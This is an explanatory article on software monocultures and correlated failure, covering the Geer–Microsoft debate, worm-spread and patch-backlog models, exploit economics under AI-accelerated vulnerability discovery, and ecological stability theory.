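# Software monoculture and correlated failure when AI finds the flaws

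## What a software monoculture is and why it is disputed

A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and therefore share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where it means a single crop covering a large area. Security researchers adopted it around the turn of the century to describe the danger that an attacker who learns how to break into one of these computers knows how to break into all of them. For years the standard example was Microsoft Windows. The idea now also applies to shared components, because machines that look quite different often contain the same code.

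OpenSSL, for example, is a library, a package of ready-made code for other programs, that encrypts internet connections. Thousands of products use it, including web servers, routers and e-mail systems, because good encryption is hard to write and OpenSSL is free. It is a dependency of each of those products, meaning software they need in order to run. It is also one layer of a software stack, the set of layers a service runs on, such as the operating system, language runtime, libraries and management tools. Two firms can run rival products on rival operating systems and still share a layer. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read private data from the memory of many servers. That year Dan Geer, the security specialist who had led the campaign against the Windows monoculture a decade earlier, wrote that the problem no longer centred on Windows. According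 to Slashdot's summary, he was now worried about reused packages like OpenSSL.

Heartbleed was a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone first uses or reveals it. A patch protects a system only after the owner installs it, so every system has an exposure window, the time from when an exploit first becomes available until that system is patched. Finding vulnerabilities used to take skilled people a lot of time, but automated exploit discovery uses AI or other programs to find vulnerabilities and build exploits with little human work. Since April 2026, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix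 and Faler, 2026).

People fear that a monoculture will lead to correlated failure, meaning that systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A thousand hard disks wear out on different days, but a thousand computers with the same flaw can go down in the same hour because they have a common cause, a single event or flaw that makes several systems fail. The event can be an attack or a faulty update from a supplier. Correlation may not increase the average yearly loss, but it increases the tail risk, which is the probability of a very large loss.

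### Why monocultures form

A software monoculture can form without anyone planning it. Software is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy, so the supplier with the most customers can charge the lowest price. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) lists other advantages of cloning a single design: machines behave consistently, programs move easily between them, and debugging, distribution and maintenance become simpler. Compatibility also pushes buyers toward the same product. Anyone who exchanges documents with Microsoft Office users has a reason to buy Office, and in the early 2000s that usually meant buying Windows as well.

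Training is another reason to use a single system, since a technician who knows it can look after thousands of copies. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disrupted Continental Airlines, and the airline's head of information security, Andre Gold, considered diversifying. He decided against it because each additional system would need its own specialists, as he explained in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

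A shared product also has one team fixing bugs for everyone. A single fix to OpenSSL protects every product that adopts it. How much this helps depends on the team. Nearly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, according to Quintin (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP project has one full-time employee.

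### The case against uniformity

The security argument against software monoculture came from biology. Forrest and her co-authors at the University of New Mexico pointed out that an ecosystem becomes more susceptible to fire, infestation and disease once a few species dominate it. Vertebrate immune systems differ between individuals, which helps keep a disease from spreading through a whole population. Manufacturers, by contrast, try to make every copy of a computer identical, so a script that breaks into one machine will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for one particular machine, only the most valuable sites would be worth the effort, and those sites could afford stronger protection. Forrest and her co-authors acknowledged that the idea was not wholly new, since analysts of the 1988 Morris worm had already noticed that it could infect only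 a few types of machine.

Their remedy was artificial diversity, which automatically varies copies of one program, for example by randomising the memory layout. In a small trial, it disrupted one known attack. They expected it to cost far less than design diversity, in which separately written programs do the same job. They conceded that many exploitable holes lie in code that does exactly what its programming language prescribes, and that varying arbitrary implementation details does nothing about those.

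Six years after Forrest's group argued for variety between copies of one program, the public argument was about variety between suppliers. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), described two ways an attack on computers can threaten a whole society. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or it can cascade from machine to machine. A state can concentrate its defences around the few unique targets. Cascades are harder to stop because they spread most easily at the edges of the network, on desktops whose owners know least about security. Redundancy, the usual engineering defence against failure, does not help either, because an attack can reach a spare computer through the same flaw. The remaining defence is diversification, which Geer and colleagues likened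 to growing more than one crop.

They then turned to Microsoft, whose Windows system by one count made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that Microsoft kept users on Windows by tying its applications to the operating system through interfaces that outsiders could neither see nor rely on. This integration also made the code large and complicated. Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, and if complexity grows with the square of code size, it should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from code size instead of counting flaws. Their points about patching hold up better. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003. Home users could not keep up, and operators of critical infrastructure did not dare install patches without long testing. The Slammer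 worm had spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in any critical industry or in government. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and to offer Office and its other main products on rival platforms. They also wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them. They did not want to break up Microsoft, because they thought that would only produce two monopolies.

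The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals, published the report on 24 September 2003 and stated that its authors had reached their conclusions independently. The next day @stake, a security consultancy that worked for Microsoft, announced that Geer, its chief technology officer, no longer worked there. HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003) carried @stake's statement that it had not sanctioned his part in the report, along with denials that Microsoft had called for his dismissal. Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003) reports that Geer was not convinced, because @stake gave Tuesday as his last day but he had introduced himself to reporters as its employee on Wednesday. He also said that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and all had declined. These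 events don't affect whether the report's argument is sound, but they help explain why an engineering question became for some years a quarrel about Microsoft.

### The case for uniformity

Michael Gartenberg, research director at the analyst firm Jupiter Research, argued that attackers go where the users are and would target any system that became popular, so monoculture had nothing to do with it (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*). Macintosh owners had suffered plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that finding a flaw and building an exploit cost about the same whether the software has a thousand users or a billion, so attackers concentrate on widely used systems.

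Gartenberg's point only partly rebuts the monoculture argument. If popularity attracts attackers, they gain less from each exploit in a market divided among several systems, which is close to what Forrest and her co-authors had argued. His point does count against anyone who thinks Linux would be safe in the place of Windows, but Geer did not think that. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," he told Olavsrud's publication.

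The managerial objection is stronger. A firm with one system can set it up properly, watch it closely and patch it quickly, whereas a firm with two has to divide its money and attention. Gartner, a large research firm, argued both sides within three years. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that in October 2003 Gartner advised organisations to run other platforms in certain areas, so that some users would escape an attack on Windows. By 2006 its analyst John Pescatore told eWeek that the cost of ownership "skyrockets because of diversity".

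Diversity also increases the number of flaws an organisation has to deal with. The Computer Emergency Response Team, which warns the public about vulnerabilities, issued 29 advisories in the previous year, and 16 of them concerned Linux or other open-source products. A firm that ran both Windows and Linux had to follow the advisories for both, and an intruder who needed only one way in had two systems to try.

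Both sides can be right because they count different losses. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance each year of suffering a ruinous attack. A country that runs one system everywhere has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it runs two systems, half and half, and the attacks are independent, it has an 18% chance of losing half its computers and a 1% chance of losing them all. The average loss is 10% either way. Running two systems makes some loss almost twice as likely, which matters to a manager who wants to avoid any break-in, but it makes total loss ten times less likely, which matters to a government that fears collapse. The 18% and 1% figures depend heavily on the attacks being independent. That assumption fails if the two systems share flaws or if one attacker prepares exploits for both.

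### The 2004 debate and after

Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist and a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, at the annual technical conference of the computing association USENIX in Boston on 30 June 2004. The moderator was Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, one of the nine academics who had declined to sign the report.

Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, argued mostly from biology, but his best argument was about unknown flaws. He said every worldwide outbreak to date had used flaws that were already public. Other flaws must exist that only a few people know about, and because nobody can patch those, anyone who chooses a monoculture risks an attack on the whole population. Geer also answered Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who had denied that any monoculture existed because no two Windows machines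 have the same settings, patches and antivirus files. Geer replied that Ranum had confused a monoculture with a set of clones. He counted a population as a monoculture once common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it. That is fair as a definition, but it makes the claim that a monoculture exists harder to test, because Geer did not say where the threshold lies.

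Charney argued that diversifying operating systems would not work. Windows machines already varied more than people thought, he said, and if two systems each had half the market, attackers would write attacks for both. They might not even need to, since Slammer had infected less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet and still caused great disruption through the traffic it generated. On that reasoning, he said, operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions", as quoted in eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*. He added, from his cases as a prosecutor, that thieves of secrets work quietly over long periods and that more variety in operating systems would do little to stop them. The live notes in *USENIX '04* (2004) record his comparison with Southwest Airlines, which flew a single type of aircraft. This simplified maintenance and let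 any pilot fly any plane, and the airline accepted the risk that regulators might one day ground that type.

Rubin polled the audience before and after the debate. Geer had a clear majority both times, though a smaller one at the end. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, whose eyewitness account is CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, raised his hand for both speakers in both polls. His votes were consistent because Geer argued that monoculture is a danger, while Charney argued that the proposed remedy would do little about it. A comment on Felten's account took Charney's point further, arguing that with three equally common systems the danger would triple, because a serious flaw in any one would be enough to flood the network. Felten allowed that modest diversity might make flooding attacks worse, but thought it would probably help against attacks that wipe hard disks.

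In December 2005 Geer argued in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that organisations had exactly two options. They could embrace monoculture, because managers can control risk consistently when everything is alike, or run from it "in the name of survivability". He also estimated from rough arithmetic that attackers already had some control over perhaps 15% of all desktops. Most organisations embraced monoculture. Microsoft adopted some of the diversity idea without giving up any market share. It announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would randomise its memory layout, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication".

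Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later questioned its argument. His *Software Monoculture*, from December 2010, still accepted that a single exploit can hit everyone who runs the same program, but it raised three objections. First, computers differ far more than cloned potatoes do: the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system in expert hands is safer than two in less expert ones. Third, two systems are "little better than one", since the potato's resilience in South America comes from hundreds of varieties. The Storm example is weaker than it looks, because the worm spread largely through e-mails that tricked people into opening them, so its reach reflects users' caution as well as differences between their machines. Schneier concluded that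 monoculture is dangerous, but that protecting the existing infrastructure matters more than varying it.

### Four links in the argument

The dispute about Microsoft rests on four claims: many systems share a flaw, someone finds it, attackers use it widely before patches arrive, and the damage spreads beyond the systems attacked. A system-wide failure happens only if all four are true.

Ranum and Schneier doubted that machines running the same software have as much in common as the word "monoculture" implies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to produce, so AI could make flaws more widely shared if the same few models write, review and test everyone's code. AI could also make shared flaws less common by cutting the cost of writing separate programs for the same job.

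The argument in Geer's speech depended on the discovery of flaws, because the owners of a monoculture cannot patch a flaw that only an attacker knows. AI makes flaws easier for attackers to find, including in obscure software that was never worth their time. It also helps owners who search first. However, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that three AI models that examined the same code agreed on only one of 121 potential flaws, so an owner who relies on one model may miss what an attacker finds with another.

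Speed determines whether attackers can exploit a flaw widely before patches arrive, and Slammer showed that even six months may not be enough time for owners to install them. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, backlogs grow and systems stay exposed for longer. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this situation. AI that writes and tests patches could shorten the exposure again, provided that haste does not cause new failures. Hendrix and Faler report that people suspected haste after a run of outages in November 2026.

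Charney based his argument on how damage spreads, noting that a worm on a fraction of a percent of machines had slowed the network for everybody else. AI could widen the spread by becoming a shared layer itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risk that a fault in one model can reach the applications that depend on it in healthcare, finance and education at once. AI could also narrow the spread if operators use it to detect an intrusion early and cut off the affected part of a network.

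## Mathematical models of shared flaws and simultaneous failure

Models can be used to calculate how much simultaneous failure follows from a given amount of shared software, speed of attack and speed of repair, but the real values of those quantities have to come from evidence outside the model. The simplest model of a monoculture ignores both speeds and needs little more than multiplication.

### A thousand firms and four platforms

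Suppose that 1,000 firms all run one platform, which has a 5% chance each year of a flaw that makes every firm fail. On average, 50 firms fail per year, but in 19 years out of 20 none fail, and in the other year all 1,000 do. The chance that at least half the firms fail together in a given year is therefore 5%.

If the firms instead split equally among four platforms, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the average loss is still 50 firms a year, or 12.5 per platform. At least half the firms fail together only if two or more platforms fail in the same year, which has about a 1.4% chance of happening. But the chance that at least one platform fails rises to about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). Investors and ecologists use the portfolio formula to describe the same effect, in which the total varies less but the average stays the same.

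The 1.4% depends on the platforms failing independently. If all four contain the same library, and flaws in that library account for 1 percentage point of each platform's 5% annual chance of failure, the chance that all four fail in one year rises from about 6 in a million to about 1%. Adding more platforms does not reduce that 1% if they also contain the library.

| | One platform | Four independent platforms | Four platforms with a common library |
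|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that fail in a year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that some platform fails | 5% | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| Chance that at least half the firms fail | 5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Chance that all the firms fail | 5% | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the library's effect is on the chance of the worst outcome. It hardly changes the chance of losing half the firms, and it slightly lowers the chance of any failure, because its failures hit all four platforms in the same year. Platforms that share no code can also fail together, because programmers make similar mistakes. Researchers measure this with a formula for coincident failure.

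Diversity also doesn't help a firm that needs all four platforms. A firm might run one platform itself while its bank, payroll company and main supplier run the other three. It stops whenever any of them fails, which happens in 18.5% of years, almost four times as often as under a monoculture. If all 1,000 firms depended on all four platforms, they would all stop together in 18.5% of years, and one platform for everybody would be safer. A firm that runs four platforms and can manage with any one of them stops in only about 6 years in a million. So the number of platforms matters less than whether firms can keep working when one is down.

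Diversity works best against rare failures. If AI doubled each platform's yearly chance of failing to 10%, the chance of losing at least half the firms would double under the monoculture, but with four platforms it would rise almost fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.2%. At least two of the four must fail, so the chance grows roughly with the square of each platform's chance. Once each platform's yearly chance passes about 23%, four platforms are more likely than one to lose at least half the firms, though still much less likely to lose them all.

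In these figures, two failures count as simultaneous if they happen in the same year. If flaws struck at random and each outage lasted a week, half the firms would be down in the same week in only about 0.05% of years. An attacker can make the outages overlap by collecting exploits for several platforms and using them all on the same day.

### How fast a worm spreads

For an attack that spreads by itself, the chance of mass failure depends on a race between infection and repair. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver analysed the Code Red worm, which broke into web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random until it found another vulnerable one. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this with one equation:

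da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the fraction of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected, t is time in hours, and K is the number of vulnerable servers that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. The infected fraction grows exponentially at first, doubling every 0.69/K hours, and levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable servers to infect.

K is proportional to the share of internet addresses that belong to vulnerable machines, because a random guess is less likely to hit a vulnerable machine when there are fewer of them. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the traffic that one organisation received and found K = 1.8 for the first outbreak and about 0.7 when the same worm resumed spreading on 1 August. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. They had no separate count of fixed servers,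 so the result shows that the equation is plausible but does not test it.

Halving a platform's share therefore halves the growth rate of a worm that attacks it, but this gains defenders very little time against a fast worm. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and reached at least 75,000 in all. By the equation, a worm that doubles this fast should get from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in under 3 minutes. Slammer took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. With half as many vulnerable machines the equation gives just over 5 minutes, and with a quarter, as in the four-platform example, it gives about 10, which is still too little time for anyone to organise a defence.

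Moore and colleagues expected a worm of this kind to infect even a population of 20,000 in under an hour. Their prediction held in 2004, when the Witty worm spread among only about 12,000 vulnerable computers. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found that Witty took 30 minutes longer than Slammer to infect its targets. Witty "nailed just about all of them", the researcher Colleen Shannon told the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

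To find out when diversity does more than delay a worm, one has to add repair, which Staniford and colleagues left out. Suppose that owners patch a fraction r of all machines each hour, infected or not, and that patching removes the worm. Early in the outbreak, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, the equation becomes

da/dt = (K − r)a

An infected machine tries s addresses per hour, and a share v of addresses is vulnerable, so early in the outbreak it infects K = sv machines per hour. The outbreak grows if K is larger than r, the hourly rate at which infected machines stop spreading the worm, and dies out if K is smaller. Diversity therefore stops a worm only if it brings the share of addresses that the worm can attack below r/s.

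To stop a worm, owners have to patch within an average time of 1/K, which was 33 minutes for Code Red and about 12 seconds for Slammer. Halving the vulnerable share would have doubled these limits to 67 minutes and 25 seconds. But owners took 11 days to fix roughly half the Code Red servers, and at that pace the vulnerable share would have had to fall several hundredfold to stop the worm.

By contrast, diversity can stop an attack that spreads slowly. If each victim infects one new victim every ten days and owners take 15 days on average to patch, each victim infects an average of 1.5 others before it is patched, and the attack grows. If the platform's share is halved, each victim infects a new one only every 20 days, or an average of 0.75 before it is patched, so the attack dies out. Halving the share is enough because patching was already close to keeping up with the spread.

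The threshold also depends on the worm searching at random. An attacker can instead list vulnerable machines in advance. Staniford and colleagues calculated that a worm with a complete list could infect almost all of its targets in under 30 seconds. With such a list, a smaller share of vulnerable machines limits the number of victims but does not slow the attack.

### Geer's calculation and the 43% threshold

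Geer used the same arithmetic as the four-platform example for a single company in the December 2005 article in which he set out the two options for monocultures. If each computer has a chance x of infection over the whole period of a threat, and the company has y computers, the chance that at least one becomes infected is

1 − (1 − x)^y

With x = 5% and y = 4, this gives the 18.5% above. Geer asked how small x must be for the company to have an even chance of escaping infection. The answer is about 1 in 7,200 for 5,000 computers and 1 in 144,000 for 100,000. He then applied this to web browsing, supposing that there were 25 million websites and every employee visited one at random. About 3,400 infected sites would give the 5,000-person company an even chance of infection, and about 175 would do the same for the company of 100,000.

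The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance that at least one computer is infected. Geer presented it as the chance of "taking down the enterprise", openly assuming that an infection spreads to every computer once it is inside. His conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. At 1 in 7,200, a company with 5,000 computers should expect 0.7 infected machines. If only one infection in ten spread throughout the company, the chance of losing every computer would be about 7% instead of 50%. Monoculture matters here only through the assumption about spread, since infections pass more easily between identical computers, and the formula has no term for market share. The formula also treats employees as independent, though in practice they visit many of the same sites.

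Geer's article also cited a finding by Sean Gorman of George Mason University that things get sharply worse when a single platform reaches 43% of the computers that communicate with one another. *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, by Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes how they reached such a figure. They simulated a network of 12,000 nodes in which a few hubs have many connections and most nodes have few, a pattern that other researchers had found in the internet's routers. They made a random 1% of the nodes vulnerable to an attack, let it spread through them, and counted the nodes it cut off. They then repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. The number of disconnected nodes rose in a straight line until 43% of nodes were vulnerable, where it jumped almost vertically.

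When Gorman and colleagues made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, the network reached the corresponding point at about 17%. They warned against treating the results as "hard numbers", because other networks, attacks and flaws could give very different ones. They had tested one artificial network and had not included repair. Geer drew a stronger conclusion from the figure, estimating that the laptops at security conferences, where no system had much more than a third of the total, had "approximately zero chance of cascade failure".

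The 43% figure is too fragile to justify a legal limit on market share. The gap between 43% and 17% is more useful because it suggests that a platform's overall share can be a poor guide to the risk it poses. A product with a modest share can threaten a whole network if it runs on the machines that connect all the others.

### What an exploit costs and what it earns

The 1,000-firm example treats the 5% as a property of the platform, as if flaws struck like lightning. Attackers choose their targets, however. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple equation for attackers who want money:

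value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An attacker pays to develop an exploit only once, so widely used software is the better target even though its makers usually protect it better. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper.

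Suppose an attacker expects to make $1,000 from each of the 1,000 firms and an exploit costs $400,000. With one platform, the attack brings in $1 million, for a profit of $600,000. With four platforms, each exploit reaches 250 firms and brings in $250,000, which is less than it costs, so the attacker targets none of them. Diversity has therefore lowered the yearly chance of failure, a benefit that was not included in the earlier multiplication.

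If AI reduces the cost of an exploit to $100,000, attacking any of the four platforms yields a profit of $150,000. An attacker who builds all four exploits reaches every firm and makes $600,000, the same profit that the monoculture used to yield. Rare software was safe because attacking it was unprofitable, and it loses that safety when exploits become cheap. Some protection against total failure remains, because four exploits have to work instead of one.

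Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, note that if three or four software stacks run 90% of all machines, one working exploit for each is enough to put 90% of machines at risk. They define a flaw's exposure as the product of three numbers: how common its type is among all flaws, the software's share of deployed machines, and the probability that someone exploits it. A rare type of flaw can therefore create more exposure than a common one if it is in widely used software. The product is a fair way to rank flaws, but it treats the share of machines and the probability of exploitation as independent, whereas the equation for an attack's value implies that people are more likely to exploit a flaw when more machines have it.

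Some evidence suggests that attackers have been selective. According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, out of more than 200,000 published vulnerabilities. They also cite a RAND study in which the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. If the effort of building exploits is the main reason attackers ignore the rest, making exploits easier to build should raise the proportion they use.

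Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker can tolerate an unreliable AI. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that rare software can endanger more than its own users, because an attacker can enter through an unmaintained component and move from there into more sensitive systems. The firm that depends on all four platforms is exposed in much the same way.

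These arguments need two qualifications. First, finding a possible flaw is only part of the cost of an exploit, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) cautions that a working chain of exploits still costs more than running the model. AI also reduces costs for owners, who can use it to understand code, reproduce a flaw and draft a fix. Rarely used programs may gain the most, because before AI they seldom had enough users to pay for a thorough search, but somebody still has to run that search. Second, the equation covers only attackers who want profit. A government might willingly spend $400,000 to disrupt 250 particular firms.

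### When discovery outpaces repair

Cheaper searching finds more flaws, and every flaw that owners hear about needs repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* describes a company as a network of systems, each with a pool of U undiscovered flaws and a backlog of B flaws that the owner knows about but has not repaired. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

dB/dt = θkλU − min(B, μ)

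New code adds flaws to the pool of undiscovered flaws, U, at rate η. Without AI, people discover a fraction λ of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that fraction by k. Flaws also disappear at rate χ before anyone finds them, for example when the owner retires old code. Only a fraction θ of discoveries need action, and the owner can repair at most μ flaws per period. The repair backlog grows when θkλU exceeds μ, so the critical AI speed-up is k = μ/(θλU).

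Suppose one of the 1,000 firms has software with 1,000 undiscovered flaws. People find 1% of them a month, new code adds 10 a month, every discovery needs action, and the firm can repair 20 a month. The critical speed-up is then 2. If AI makes discovery 10 times faster, the firm discovers nearly 100 flaws in the first month. Discoveries then slow as the pool of undiscovered flaws shrinks, and in the long run they settle at 10 a month, as many as new code adds, whatever the speed-up. But the backlog of unrepaired flaws peaks at about 580 after 22 months and takes about seven and a half years to clear. If the firm could repair 40 a month, the backlog would peak at about 270 and clear in under two and a half years.

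Faster discovery therefore causes a long but temporary overload, unless new code adds flaws faster than the firm can repair them, in which case the backlog never clears. AI that writes a lot of careless code could make the backlog permanent by raising η.

The harm from a backlog depends on how quickly attackers build exploits. If repair takes a time T, building a reliable exploit normally takes δ after discovery, and AI makes that m times faster, the exposure window is T − δ/m, or zero if that is negative. If δ is 22 days, as in the RAND study, then without AI a firm that patches in 20 days has no exposure window, and a firm that patches in 60 days has one of 38 days. If AI makes exploits 10 times faster to build, the windows become about 18 and 58 days, so the faster firm is no longer fully protected. A speed-up of that size is plausible. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and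 colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign against the print-management software PaperCut in which an attacker with hundreds of AI agents got from recently disclosed flaws to a first working break-in in under four hours. Overload adds to the harm, because staff who receive more reports than they can assess leave urgent flaws waiting behind trivial ones.

The same model also covers spread between systems, with a threshold much like the one for worms. A compromise spreads through the company's network if κρ(M) exceeds δc, where κ scales the overall strength of spread and δc is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. The spectral radius of the matrix of connections, ρ(M), measures how readily the network as a whole passes a compromise on. A larger backlog raises ρ(M) by making a system easier to infect, but most of that rise comes from the first few flaws. At the setting used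 for the main simulations, one unrepaired flaw gives a system 42% of its maximum susceptibility and five give it 94%, so cutting a backlog from 500 flaws to 50 would do almost nothing to prevent spread.

The simulations, which used only synthetic data, ran 260 systems for 70 time steps with AI speed-ups from 1 to 10. According to the abstract, segmentation, which weakens the links between systems, can limit spread more effectively than faster repair alone in networks with large hubs. But in the results for such a network at a speed-up of 8, doubling repair capacity limited compromise more than weakening the links by 60%. Compromise, weighted by how critical each system is, was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with weaker links and 0.62 with both.

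A more important limitation for the monoculture question is that each system in the model has its own flaws, so no single exploit compromises many systems at once. If the 1,000 firms all ran the same platform, their backlogs would contain the same flaws and peak in the same months.

### What happens if both sides speed up

Two models that treat vulnerabilities as a queue waiting for repair suggest that equal gains from AI for attackers and defenders do not always cancel out, because the result depends on what speeds up. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats each flaw as a race between patching and exploitation. When flaws, attacks and repairs all came four times faster, the number of open flaws stayed the same, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When only attackers had AI, exploits rose to 13.23.

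Exploits rose fourfold because everything in the model happened four times as fast, including the arrival of new flaws, so each flaw was as likely to end in an exploit as before. The attack-only result is worse, with more than six times as many exploits from four times as many flaws. Yun and colleagues also fitted a more general version to 4,410 real vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects and closely matched the size of the backlog. A small number of flaws took far longer to repair than the rest. The data covered when people found and fixed flaws but not attacks, so the fit supports the backlog part of the model but does not test the exploit rates.

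In a model by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers attract other attackers to a flaw for as long as it stays open. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the growth rate of attackers is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity. Spare patching capacity is the patching rate minus the arrival rate of flaws. At the model's starting values, the attacker growth rate was 0.15, the discovery rate was 0.25 and spare patching capacity was 0.20, which gave an average of 34 exploits per flaw.

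They then doubled the abilities of both sides. Attacker growth rose to 0.55 while discovery rose only to 0.50. The few flaws that stayed open for a very long time then drew so many attacks that the average per flaw became infinite. Real attackers are finite in number, and in a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades with time, attacker numbers cannot grow forever.

The infinite average also depends on assuming that AI does not change how fast attackers strike. In the model each attacker strikes at a rate of 0.25 and then leaves, and Cosandal and colleagues kept that rate fixed to isolate the other effects. If it doubled along with everyone's other abilities, the attackers' growth rate would be 0.30 instead of 0.55, and the same formula would give an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, four-fifths less than before the doubling.

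### The numbers that AI changes

AI could change at least eight quantities in these models. Three could rise or fall, while the other five could each move in only one direction. A prediction depends on how far each moves.

| Quantity | Direction AI could push it |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disabling flaw | Up if attackers search first, down if owners do |
| Part of that chance that comes from common code | Up if a few models write everyone's software, down if AI makes separate programs cheap |
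| Rate at which an infection finds new victims (s) | Up |
| Rate of repair (r or μ) | Up if AI writes and tests patches |
| Cost of an exploit | Down |
| Speed of discovery (k) | Up |
| New flaws in new code (η) | Up or down, depending on the quality of AI-written code |
| Time needed to build an exploit (δ/m) | Down |

None of the models can supply these values. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* suggests that a company estimate several of them from its own records. It could estimate k by comparing the number of findings with and without AI tools, and μ from the rate at which staff close repair tickets. The effect of a backlog on the spread of an attack is much harder to measure, because a company would need records of many incidents. Studies of AI discovery rates provide some of the remaining values.

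All three models of discovery and repair also lack a term for whether owners and attackers find the same flaws. If they mostly do, an owner who searches first removes most of the flaws an attacker would have used. If they mostly do not, as Mitchell's report suggests, an owner can fix a long backlog of flaws and still leave attackers with almost all of theirs.

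## Evidence from ecology and crop disease

The four-platform example shows what diversity can do when platforms fail independently. Ecologists and plant scientists have studied how close living populations come to that independence. The argument in the 1997 and 2003 papers that compared computers to species and crops comes from their fields.

### Elton, May and the stability of ecosystems

The English ecologist Charles Elton argued in his 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* that simple communities are fragile. One of his arguments, according to *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*, was that mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously. He inferred that richer communities would be steadier, but nobody had tested this. Three years earlier, according to *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (2026), Robert MacArthur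 had similarly reasoned that a food web is more stable if energy has more alternative paths through it.

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, tested the idea mathematically. He imagined a community of S species in balance. Each species, if left alone, returns to its usual numbers after a disturbance. May then let the species affect one another at random. The connectance C is the probability that any two species interact, and σ is the standard deviation of the strength of their effects, measured against a species' tendency to correct itself, which he set at 1. When S is large, the community almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

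σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. About SC other species push on each species. Some push up and others down, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, but in a large enough community it still overwhelms the species' self-correction. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, √(SC) must stay below 5, so the community can have fewer than 250 species. If the interactions are twice as strong, the limit falls to about 62.

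*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic, a counterexample to the belief that complexity must bring stability. May did not conclude that rainforests are about to collapse, but his paper did contain a hint about what brings stability. He compared two ways of arranging the same number of links among 12 species. Practically none of the communities were stable when the links ran at random across all 12 species, but 35% were when he confined the links to three separate blocks of four.

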